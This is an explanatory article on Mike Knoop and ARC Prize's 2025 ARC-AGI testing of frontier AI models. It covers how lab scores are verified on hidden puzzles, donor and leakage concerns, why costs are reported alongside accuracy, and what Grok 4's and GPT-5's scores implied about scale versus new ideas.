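# Mike Knoop on ARC Prize's 2025 tests of frontier AI models

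## Who Knoop is, what the tests measure and how a lab's score is verified

Mike Knoop is a software entrepreneur who co-founded Zapier, whose product connects web applications, and later the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems with puzzles. The puzzles, called ARC-AGI, are meant to be easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. During 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores for new models. Knoop commented on several of these scores, asking what each had cost and whether it brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer.

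Knoop uses "AGI" to mean a system that can pick up new skills efficiently and apply them. The definition comes from François Chollet, the engineer who devised the puzzles in 2019. Knoop rejects the more common definition, a system that outperforms people at most economically useful work, because he thinks narrow AI could meet it. He explained why in *The ARC Prize*, a mid-2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A person can learn a new card game in a few hours, he argued, but engineers had to start almost from scratch for each game when building the AI systems that beat people at Go or poker.

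In the same interview, Knoop explains how he got involved. In 2022 he stopped running product and engineering at Zapier to do AI research inside the company. A paper from that January, on getting language models to write out their intermediate steps, had made him wonder whether the field was on track for AGI. He went through the available benchmarks and found that models were reaching human level on nearly all of them, faster each year, but that progress on Chollet's puzzles was slowing. He took that as a sign that the puzzles measured something the other benchmarks missed, and proposed a much larger prize for solving them.

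Knoop and Chollet founded ARC Prize in April 2024, opened a $1 million competition that June and at first paid for everything themselves. Both volunteered as hosts while Greg Kamradt and Bryan Landers ran the contest. In January, ARC Prize (2025) announced that the project would become a nonprofit foundation, with Kamradt as president and Kamradt, Knoop and Chollet on the board. So Kamradt leads the organisation that runs the tests, and Knoop comments on the results as a co-founder and board member. Knoop also works at Ndea, the AI research company he and Chollet started.

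### The puzzles and the people who solved them

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In every pair, some unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a fresh grid. Grids can be as large as 30 cells by 30, in ten colours, and a language model receives them as rows of digits. Here is an invented example, far simpler than the real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

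```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
0 3 0    0 3 0     5 0 0    5 0 0     0 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 3 0     0 0 0 -> 5 0 0     0 0 7 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0     0 0 0    5 0 0     0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

The coloured cell grows into a full column, so the obvious answer has a 7 in all three rows on the right. But in both examples the coloured cell starts at the top, so colour may only spread downwards, which would leave the top right cell empty. The examples fit both rules. Solvers, human or machine, get two attempts at each test grid partly for this reason. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 in March, it explained that some tasks are ambiguous enough to need two guesses, and that the second attempt also makes up for unintended flaws in a puzzle.

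The puzzles require only ideas that small children already grasp, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, and no language or facts about the world. The designers also try to give every puzzle its own rule, so that studying for the test should not help. In 2024, Knoop defended keeping some puzzles private for the same reason, arguing that very few people had seen them, so a program that solved them could not have trained on the answers.

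The original set, ARC-AGI-1, was vulnerable to brute force, which means trying enormous numbers of candidate programs until one fits. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a later analysis of the first contest, held in 2020, found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, mostly in this way. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but drops the puzzles that were solved by brute force. Its grids are larger, and several rules often interact. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

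The foundation divides ARC-AGI-2 into four sets.

| Set | Puzzles | Who sees it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Anyone | Teaching the format |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Testing one's own system |
| Semi-private | 120 | The foundation, and the labs' servers during a test | Scoring commercial models; the contest's running leaderboard |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted people | Final contest scores |

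To find out whether people could do the puzzles, the foundation brought just over 400 volunteers into a conference room in San Diego and paid them $115 to $150 a session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Kamradt said in a 2025 talk at an AI Engineer conference that the team tested people in person to protect the puzzles. At the launch in March, the foundation reported an average score of 60% and said each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. The paper that followed in May gave a higher average, 66% of the tasks attempted.

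The second result shows that none of the puzzles is beyond people without special training, but no individual is known to have scored 100%. The full coverage is partly due to selection, because puzzles that fewer than two people could solve were left out of the evaluation sets. For comparing a model with a typical person, 60% or 66% is the better yardstick.

The competition's Grand Prize set a much higher bar, offering $700,000 for a score of 85% on the private set under a tight limit on computing. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gave the limit as $0.42 a task, which matches the roughly $50 of computing allowed per entry, spread over 120 puzzles. The archived competition rules from ARC Prize mention about $2.50 a task, but at that rate 120 puzzles would cost $300, so the lower figure fits the $50 allowance better. Entries also ran without internet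 access, which ruled out commercial models. Nobody claimed the prize in 2025. The best entry scored 24% at $0.20 a task, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*.

### How a commercial model gets a verified score

Models such as Grok or GPT run on their makers' servers, so the foundation can test them only by sending its puzzles to those servers. The 2026 version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets the terms for this testing.

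A lab can ask for a test, but the foundation chooses which models to test. It favours widely used commercial models from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a company to build something generally useful rather than just good at one test. The provider must agree to keep none of the data. Staff then write a settings file that fixes the model's reasoning effort and output limit, and run the model on the semi-private puzzles with software that anyone can inspect. The model gets a puzzle and returns a grid. It has no code tools and no web search, since a search could leak a hidden puzzle onto the internet.

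The score comes from a single run, which may cost no more than $10,000 at the provider's public prices. The foundation publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of the end of the test if the model is already on sale. Sponsors cannot add their own embargo.

A score from a single run over 120 puzzles depends partly on luck. Each puzzle is worth 0.83 of a percentage point. Assuming ordinary sampling error, a model with a true success rate of 16% would score between about 13% and 19% two times in three. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, and the foundation's paper treats ARC-AGI-2 scores under 5% as noise.

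The core of these rules already applied in 2025. The foundation introduced the semi-private set in mid-2024 to check closed models. The spending cap existed by December 2024, because Willison (2024) quotes Chollet reporting an OpenAI result at the leaderboard's "stated" $10,000 limit. By May 2025, a public testing policy restricted which companies and models were eligible for testing. The data agreements, the single run and the 30-day deadline appear in the 2026 text, which doesn't say when they were introduced, so the 2025 scores may not all have met these three rules.

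xAI's Grok 4, which Elon Musk unveiled on 9 July 2025, is the best-documented case from that year. The account is Kamradt's, as told to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. xAI contacted the foundation before the launch with results of its own. The foundation ran the model on puzzles that the xAI team could not see, and confirmed them. Whatever a lab brings along, Kamradt said, is "not verified unless we verify it". The foundation also approved the results slide that xAI showed at the event.

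That sequence is a decent test for one kind of cheating, memorising the public answers. xAI had no access to the hidden puzzles, so its own figures must have come from public ones. If Grok 4 had only memorised those answers, its score should have dropped on the hidden puzzles. The drop would have been easy to spot on ARC-AGI-2 because the foundation matched the sets for difficulty.

The check does not rule out that xAI trained Grok 4 with the test in mind. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review of the model on the forum LessWrong, accepts the result as real but argues that xAI probably did this, since Grok 4 did better on ARC-AGI-2 than its general performance would suggest. That may well be right, but it would not break any rule, because the foundation publishes 1,000 training puzzles for people to train on. A hidden set catches memorised answers but is much less useful against heavy practice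 on similar puzzles, a problem that Knoop and his colleagues took up at the end of the year.

Knoop does not seem to have described the Grok 4 check himself. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025) summarizes an interview he gave nine days after the launch. In that summary, he comments on what xAI's result means for the field, but not on how the foundation confirmed it.

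### ARC Prize Verified, and who pays

By autumn companies were quoting ARC-AGI scores at product launches and in fundraising. Many of these scores were not comparable, because each company chose its own puzzles and prompting methods. On 4 November ARC Prize (2025) responded with the ARC Prize Verified programme. Only scores that the foundation had measured on hidden puzzles would count as verified, and the models that earned them would get a badge.

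The programme also brought in four academics to audit the method: the psychologist Todd Gureckis of New York University, the computer scientist Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. The panel provides real outside scrutiny, but under the 2026 policy it reviews the general approach rather than every result. It now has three members, as Van den Broeck is no longer on it.

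In the same announcement the foundation welcomed donations from five AI labs, the first it had taken from any AI lab. They were probably Ndea, xAI, Google, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, the five labs listed among the supporters on ARC Prize's home page that month. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, a donor list from March 2026, shows $100,000 from Google, $25,000 from Nous and $10,000 from Prime Intellect. By August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation*, reported contributions included $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea.

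So the foundation was taking money from xAI within four months of vouching for xAI's launch slide. It says that donations don't affect what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes, and that it discloses its donors. This is fairly convincing for the scores themselves, because an answer grid is either right or wrong, the testing software is open, and the foundation publishes models' outputs on the public puzzles for others to check.

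Sponsors would have more room to influence which models are tested and how the next benchmark is designed. The foundation's policy rules out any special influence for sponsors over how benchmarks develop. That is hard to reconcile with its donor page, which offers "select donors" a place in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and possible board or advisory roles to the largest contributors.

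Knoop also has a possible conflict of interest. His company, Ndea, is the largest donor in those reports, and some of its staff contributed candidate puzzles to ARC-AGI-2. The policy requires board members to disclose an interest in any lab whose models the foundation tests, and to stay out of decisions about that lab. It doesn't cover a less direct concern. Ndea is pursuing its own route to AGI, which looks more attractive when existing models fall short on the benchmark. This is a reason to keep the measured scores separate from Knoop's conclusions about them, though it isn't evidence that anyone distorted a result.

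He does not appear to have replied in public to doubts about the lab money. The closest thing to a reply is the technical report he co-wrote in January 2026, in which Chollet and colleagues thank OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for working with the foundation on verification.

### What the labs' servers see

The same report, which Knoop co-authored, concedes that the semi-private puzzles have passed through commercial systems and carry "some risk of leakage". All outside testing of closed models has this problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on how outsiders can evaluate proprietary AI, argues that when evaluators cannot protect their own material, it is hard to trust their independence or their results.

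The foundation had already seen a hidden test set become less reliable without anyone stealing it. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores. Each score hinted at which changes to a program had helped, and with enough hints a team could tune its program to puzzles it had never seen.

To keep the semi-private set from leaking, the foundation relies mainly on the no-retention agreements and on releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also tracks the gap between a model's public and semi-private scores. If models score higher on the public puzzles, which they may have trained on, and that gap then shrinks, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked.

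This last safeguard looks weak for ARC-AGI-2. The foundation matched the evaluation sets' difficulty for humans to within about one percentage point, so a model should score nearly the same on both whether it has seen neither set or both. A comparison with the fully private set would help distinguish these cases, but the foundation cannot make it for a closed commercial model, because sending those puzzles to a lab's servers would expose them too.

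## Why Knoop wanted every score reported with its cost

Even on hidden puzzles, a model's score depends partly on how much computation it uses to answer. This mattered little while language models answered immediately, but it began to matter in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Engineers use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a model uses to answer, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A lab can increase test-time compute by letting the model write for longer, or by running it many times on the same question and choosing the most common answer.

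ARC Prize argued in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a system with variable test-time compute has no objective single score, only a score for each amount of compute. It gave the example of GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, which scored 9% on the public puzzles when the foundation tested it in the usual way. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% with the same model by having it write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and checking every program against the puzzle's examples. Some of that gain came from the method, but accuracy also rose log-linearly with the number of programs, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points.

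The full version of o1 let users choose a reasoning level, and its scores varied with that choice. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists 20.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.43 a puzzle, 31% at $0.79 and 35% at $1.31. If a lab compared its own model's 35% with a rival's cheapest result, the gap would mostly reflect the difference in spending.

Knoop's bluntest version of the argument is in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, posted on 5 June 2025. He wrote that labs should report every benchmark result on two axes, accuracy and cost, because extra accuracy can be bought: "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." The writer is almost certainly Knoop. The post is in the first person and cites growth in the use of Zapier's AI. TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025), a summary of an interview two weeks later, attributes the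 same argument and the remark about marketing to him.

Cost also matters to Knoop because his definition of AGI is based on efficiency, and a system that finds the answer by trying everything has shown little efficiency. The foundation estimated in 2024 that blind search could beat ARC-AGI-1, but only by generating over 100 million candidate programs per puzzle. If the score were reported without its cost, readers couldn't distinguish such a search from a system that worked out the rule in a few tries.

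### From o3-preview to the released o3

The foundation made cost a required part of its reports in December 2024, after testing an unreleased OpenAI model now known as o3-preview. Chollet described the test in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At OpenAI's direction, the foundation ran the model with both six and 1,024 samples per puzzle. Its score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set rose from 75.7% with six samples to 87.5% with 1,024, which used about 172 times as much compute. That is a gain of roughly five points for every tenfold increase in compute.

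These were extraordinary scores at the time, and Chollet called them a real breakthrough. They were also scores for a model that nobody could buy. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and the foundation tested both at low, medium and high reasoning levels. It used 740 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, public and semi-private, or about 4,400 results in all. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives these semi-private scores:

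| Model and reasoning level | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | $0.05 | 1.6% | 21% |
| o4-mini, medium | $0.23 | 2.3% | 42% |
| o3, low | $1.22 | 1.9% | 41% |
| o3, medium | $2.52 | 2.9% | 53% |

The released o3 scored well below o3-preview. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less test-time compute available. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released o3 directly on any. The foundation thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are widely available online. Since the models differed in tuning and training data as well as compute, the drop cannot be attributed to compute alone.

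Knoop reviewed an early draft of the April post but did not write it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* quotes him as saying, "There is no compelling reason to use low if you care about accuracy." The table supports him, and he could arguably have gone further, because even a buyer who cared mainly about cost had little reason to choose o3 at low when o4-mini at medium matched its scores for about a fifth of the price. Knoop also praised o3's efficiency but noted that there was still a long way to go on ARC-AGI-2.

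The foundation suggested that medium might be a better default than high for people watching their costs. On puzzles that both levels solved, high used more tokens, the words and word fragments that providers charge for. The foundation still recommended high to people who needed the best accuracy and could afford it.

### The run that stopped at 37 answers

In April, no one could tell how much accuracy the high level added, because most of the run failed. At that level, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and timed out or produced nothing on the rest. Of the 37 answers, 82% were right, which would have put the released model between the two o3-preview scores.

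The foundation later added a complete run to its leaderboard, with a score of 60.8%. Getting 82% of 37 puzzles right means about 30 correct answers. If the model solved the same 30 in the complete run, it must have solved about 31 of the other 63 puzzles, or just under half, to reach 61.

The missing puzzles were harder, and the foundation had evidence of this before the full run. Answers that came back sooner were right more often, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. The puzzles with no answer returned were also ones the model had tended to fail at cheaper settings. The model writes for longer on hard puzzles, which makes it more likely to hit the time limit, so the limit had removed hard puzzles from the sample.

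The same thing happened to o4-mini at its high level. It answered 29 puzzles and got 89% of them right, but scored 58.7% in the full run.

The foundation's usual practice of counting every missing answer as wrong could not make the April run usable either. It did this for o3 at medium, where only seven of the 100 answers were missing, so the true score could have been at most seven points higher. At high, the same rule would have given o3 about 30%, less than it scored at low. The foundation published the partial figures, warned people not to quote them and left them off the leaderboard. That was the right decision, because the 82% turned out to be 21 points too high.

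### The accuracy–cost frontier

By June the foundation had results for every major lab's reasoning models, and Knoop used them to show what reporting cost alongside accuracy adds. Plotting the two together shows that some systems are poor choices at any budget, because another system is both cheaper and more accurate. The systems that none of the others beat on both counts form the accuracy–cost frontier. These are the main ARC-AGI-1 results from the June post, in order of cost. ARC Prize updated the tables after publication to include o3-pro, which OpenAI released on 10 June.

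| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini (low) | 16.5% | $0.01 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.04 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 21.2% | $0.05 | No, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | $0.37 | Yes |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | $0.41 | Yes |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.0% | $0.57 | No, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and others |
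| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | $1.25 | No, behind Claude Sonnet 4 and others |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | $4.16 | No, behind o3 |
| o3-preview (low) | 75.7% | $200 | Yes |

The clearest case is o3-pro, which cost about eight times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower. The 1.5-point gap on 100 puzzles could easily be luck, so o3-pro may not be worse, but the extra money bought no visible improvement on these puzzles. Similarly, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched Flash at about 15 times the cost. A ranking by accuracy alone would not show these differences in cost.

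Based on the results, Knoop recommended o3 at its medium or high setting, or the "upcoming" o3-pro, for people who needed the highest accuracy. He suggested Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini at its low setting as a first step up from ordinary language models. The o3-pro advice went out of date within days, when the model's score came out. Flash was a sensible pick, but the right balance depends on how much a correct answer is worth to the buyer. Moving from Flash to o4-mini cost 37 cents more per puzzle and raised the score by 25 points, which is a good deal if mistakes are expensive.

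A bigger limitation is that these scores come from grid puzzles, so they may be a poor guide to which model handles a company's emails best. Knoop himself wrote in his post that the rapid growth in Zapier's AI use was coming from ordinary language models, and that a business could not just swap in a reasoning model and expect a better product. That is hard to reconcile with recommending Grok 3 Mini as an easy upgrade.

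Knoop advised using ARC-AGI-1 for this sort of comparison and ARC-AGI-2 for spotting breakthroughs. The June scores show why. Claude Opus 4 led on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set, with 8.6% to o3's 6.5%, a difference of two or three puzzles out of 120. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 beat Claude Opus 4 by 25 points at less than half the cost.

A model has a score for each reasoning level, so the fullest way to report its results is as a line joining those scores, as the foundation does on its leaderboards. According to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

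### What a price can and cannot measure

The foundation calculates cost per task by multiplying the tokens a model used by the provider's public price per token, then dividing by the number of puzzles. The price per token alone is not enough, because some models write far more than others. In June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 charged nearly twice as much per output token as o3. Yet VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* (2025) reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran both through its own benchmarks, Sonnet cost $342 and o3 cost $390.

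o3-preview had no public price, so the foundation had to use another model's price, and it changed its choice twice. The token counts stayed the same, at about 335,000 per puzzle in the low-compute run and 57 million in the high-compute run. The price per million tokens in this table is calculated from the published costs.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Low compute, per puzzle | High compute, per puzzle |
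|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025, at o1-pro's price | About $600 | $200 | About $30,000 |
| December 2025, at o3-pro's price | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

Knoop explained the March change to TechCrunch, in a story that also ran as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. He said the foundation believed o1-pro was closer to o3's true cost because of the amount of test-time compute involved, but this was "still a proxy", and the leaderboard kept the label "preview" to reflect the uncertainty. He was right to be careful, because the $200 in his June table is now $26. One row of the foundation's table of o3-preview results seems to have been overlooked in the last revision. It still gives $167 a puzzle for the low-compute run on the public set, which fits o1-pro's price. At o3-pro's price it would be about $22.

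The changes had less effect on the frontier than their size suggests. At $20, $26 or $200, o3-preview had the highest score in the June table and was by far the most expensive system, so it stays on the frontier. The changes do affect the price of the last 15 points, which is 400 times the cost of o3 at the March estimate and about 50 times at the December one. Anyone who used the $200 figure to measure how quickly AI was getting cheaper would be badly misled.

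A model's price can also change while the model stays the same. On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). The next day, Willison quoted an OpenAI research manager who said the model's weights were the same. The foundation retested o3 and found no difference in performance, according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*.

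OpenAI attributed the price cut to better engineering in the systems that run the model. If so, part of the cut reflected a real gain in efficiency. But competition probably contributed too. Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80% in direct challenge to Gemini 2.5* (2025) points out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had offered nearly the same performance for a quarter of the price. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the cut came from engineering and how much from a smaller profit margin.

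The cut also affected the June comparison, because the $0.50 for o3 in the updated table appears to reflect the new price. At the old price, o3 would have cost about $2.50. That is six times as much as o4-mini for two more points, compared with about a quarter more after the cut.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it said it was starting with cost because that was the easiest of the available efficiency measures to compare between people and machines. Its current policy specifies public retail prices rather than a provider's internal costs or margins. ARC Prize does not explain this choice in the policy, though an obvious reason is that outsiders can look up retail prices but cannot check internal costs. Knoop does not seem to have defended retail prices in general. His comments to TechCrunch concern only which price to use as a stand-in for o3-preview's.

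Token counts ignore profit margins, but they can also miss differences in compute, as o3-pro suggests. Willison noted that OpenAI priced o3-pro at ten times as much per token as o3. It cost only eight times as much per puzzle, so it must have used slightly fewer billed tokens. Judged by tokens, o3-pro would look a little more efficient than o3, but it uses more compute to produce its answers, and only the price reflects that.

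METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests another option, which is to measure how much performance improves with extra spending, though it warns that there may be no consistent relationship. For a single model, this avoids much of the trouble with prices. The rate for o3-preview is five points per tenfold increase in spending at all three of the foundation's estimates, because a change in the price per token multiplies both costs equally. However, the rate doesn't show which of two models is cheaper, so it cannot replace the frontier.

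All of these measures leave out training. A lab can also raise its score by having a model practise on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand, and the cost per task excludes that expense. This is a serious gap because Knoop defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, while cost per task measures how cheaply it answers after it has learned.

Comparing the models' costs with people's has its own problems. The foundation put the human cost at $17 a puzzle, but most of that came from paying volunteers to turn up, and it thought the true figure could be as low as $2 to $5. In June 2025, o3 cost less than even the lower figure, at $0.83 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, but it solved only 6.5% of the puzzles, while the average volunteer solved about 60%. On these harder puzzles, released models fell short of people in accuracy rather than cost.

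## What Knoop and others concluded from Grok 4 and GPT-5

In June 2025, Knoop's main conclusion from that gap in accuracy was that reaching AGI would take new ideas. The foundation had tested reasoning models from every major lab on ARC-AGI-2, and none had solved even a tenth of the puzzles. In a post for ARC Prize, he argued that such uniformly poor results pointed to a limitation all the models shared. Later that month he presented the post on the talk show TBPN, where he called the field "idea constrained" and ARC-AGI-2 "completely unsaturated".

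He was arguing against the belief, which had spread since o3-preview, that more test-time compute would be enough to reach AGI. He thought the industry had made a similar mistake before, when it led the public to expect AGI from ever larger pre-training. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

### Three ways to use more thinking time

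Knoop split test-time compute into three techniques. In the first, the model writes one long chain of reasoning. Each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can detect that it is repeating itself, or drop one approach and try another.

The second is to build a better chain by recombining what the model already knows. Knoop treated a finished chain as a program, written in ordinary language, that turns a question into an answer. A lab can improve such a program by having another model grade the steps, voting between alternative steps, or going back to an earlier point after a mistake. He thought most of the frontier research was on this approach, but the labs don't publish which methods they use.

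The third technique runs the first two many times over and takes a vote, as OpenAI did with o3-preview.

Voting is the clearest example of how extra computation can stop helping. Suppose a model gives the right grid 30% of the time and scatters its mistakes over many different wrong grids. The right grid will be the most common answer, so with enough samples the vote will nearly always pick it. But if the model misreads the rule, it might give the right grid 5% of the time and each of two wrong grids 30% of the time. More samples then make the vote more likely to pick the two wrong grids, which uses up both attempts.

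In the June results, accuracy generally rose as labs combined these techniques, while efficiency fell sharply. o3-pro was an exception, as it was on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2 it cost $7.55 a puzzle, nine times as much as o3, but scored 4.9% to o3's 6.5%, a difference of two puzzles.

### Why he favoured program synthesis

Knoop thought the most promising new ideas combined deep learning, the method behind language models, with program synthesis, which means searching for an explicit program that reproduces the given examples. A program has one large advantage over a vote, which is that a computer can test it by running it on the examples. If each try has a 1% chance of finding the right program, 300 tries have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Testing on the examples will then identify it, unless a wrong program also fits them.

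The drawback is that long programs are very hard to find. With 50 basic operations to choose from, there are 2,500 possible two-step programs and more than 300 million five-step ones. Deep learning could help, because a trained network is good at predicting which programs to try first. But deep learning needs a lot of data, and in Knoop's view it works only on problems similar to its training data. Program synthesis, by contrast, can generalise from a handful of examples.

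On TBPN he supported this with two observations. First, when OpenAI introduced o3, the model's scores had risen much more in maths and coding than in legal reasoning, although a model that had learned to reason in general should have improved at all three. Second, models trained on most of humanity's written knowledge had produced hardly any new ideas. He made an exception for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly revise computer programs, but called its discoveries small.

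The first observation has another explanation, which Knoop nearly gave himself. Labs were training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and maths and code have far more of those than law does. He therefore expected scores in different fields to move further apart over the next year or two. The second observation was a fair description of mid-2025 but no longer holds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits one of the company's models with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics.

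Knoop's case is also less clear-cut because he counted o3 itself as a partial merger of deep learning and program synthesis. He said the same of AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, though he placed all three nearer to deep learning. If he is right, the labs already had a version of the idea he was calling for, and they might get more out of it just by scaling it up.

### What the two models scored

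xAI launched Grok 4 about a month after Knoop's post, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5 on 7 August. The scores and costs for both come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, except for Grok 4's exact ARC-AGI-1 score, which comes from TBPN's *GPT-5 launch day breakdown* (2025). The table adds two older models from the June results. Its last column divides the cost of a puzzle by the share of puzzles solved.

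| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (Thinking) | 66.7% | about $1 | about 16% | $2 to $4 | $12.50 to $25 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 65.7% | $0.51 | 9.9% | $0.73 | $7.40 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.3% | $0.12 | 4.4% | $0.20 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 16.5% | $0.03 | 2.5% | $0.03 | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | $1.25 | 8.6% | $1.93 | $22.40 |
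| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | 6.5% | $0.83 | $12.80 |

Neither Grok 4 nor GPT-5 beat the other on both accuracy and cost. Grok 4 had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score of any commercial model. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 for well under half the price. On ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were one puzzle apart, and GPT-5 cost half as much.

Cost per solved puzzle can mislead because it makes cheap models look good even when they solve very little. GPT-5 Nano cost $1.20 per solved puzzle but solved only three of 120. The extra cost of Grok 4's lead is a more useful measure. Over the whole set, Grok 4 solved about seven more puzzles than GPT-5 and cost roughly $150 to $390 more, or between $20 and $55 for each extra puzzle.

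Luck may account for some of that lead. If two equally good models each attempted a separate set of 120 puzzles, a gap of six points would occur about one time in six. Luck is a less likely explanation here because both models attempted the same puzzles, but the totals alone aren't enough to determine how much less likely.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims about language models, took the ARC-AGI-2 result as a sign that GPT-5 was "still part of the pack" in *GPT-5 hot take*. He also objected that OpenAI had left the comparison with Grok 4 out of its launch presentation. He had a point about the omission, but he ignored the fact that GPT-5 got its score for between a fifth and a third of what Grok 4 cost.

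### What Knoop made of Grok 4

The day after Grok 4 launched, TBPN's hosts read out a post in which Knoop gave his first verdict on the model (summarized in TBPN's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores*, 2025). He considered the progress of OpenAI's o-series on ARC-AGI-1 "a bigger deal than Grok's progression on v2 so far". The o-series (o1, o3 and their relatives) had moved the field from scaling pre-training to adapting at test time. Grok 4, he wrote, "mostly takes existing ideas and just executes them extremely well". He was impressed by how fast xAI had caught up.

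In an interview a week later, according to TBPN Digest's summary, Knoop still took the 16% mainly as evidence of how quickly labs can move once someone has established a direction, but thought it was still early. He repeated that ideas were the constraint, not compute. No public comment by Knoop on GPT-5's scores has turned up, so this account of his view of the two models relies on what he said about Grok 4.

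Ranking the o-series above Grok 4 is reasonable if the criterion is introducing something new. But that ranking is hard to reconcile with Knoop's argument in June. If careful execution of existing ideas could nearly double the best score within weeks, at least some of the uniform failure came from poor execution or too little training rather than a missing idea.

### The case for scale

xAI described its score as "nearly double" that of Claude Opus 4 and credited the model family's complex reasoning to "scaled reinforcement learning" and the use of tools. Reinforcement learning here means having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and strengthening whatever led to right answers. xAI had put as much computation into this stage as into pre-training, reportedly a first for the industry. Tools can't explain the ARC-AGI result, because the foundation doesn't allow them.

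xAI's own record makes the best argument for scale. In the June results, Grok 3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 and the small reasoning model Grok 3 Mini scored 0.4% at its low setting. The next generation scored 16%. These weren't like-for-like models, since Grok 3 ran without extended reasoning and Mini was built to be cheap. Still, a lab had gone from nothing to the top of the table with methods that Knoop himself called existing ideas.

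Others saw the result as part of a wider trend. The newsletter Interconnects wrote that benchmark progress was "in many ways going faster than ever". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, posted the ARC-AGI-2 chart and predicted that the intelligence people get will depend on "how much compute you throw at it". He was referring to Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers. But the ARC-AGI-2 score came from the ordinary version, so it is better evidence for the value of more training than of more parallel attempts.

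Low scores might also have meant that labs weren't trying. In the June interview, one of TBPN's hosts told Knoop he had heard that the labs had a kind of truce not to use reinforcement learning specifically on ARC puzzles. The host wasn't sure how real it was, and Knoop didn't address it in his answer. If the truce existed, we could learn little from the uniform failure in June about what the methods could do.

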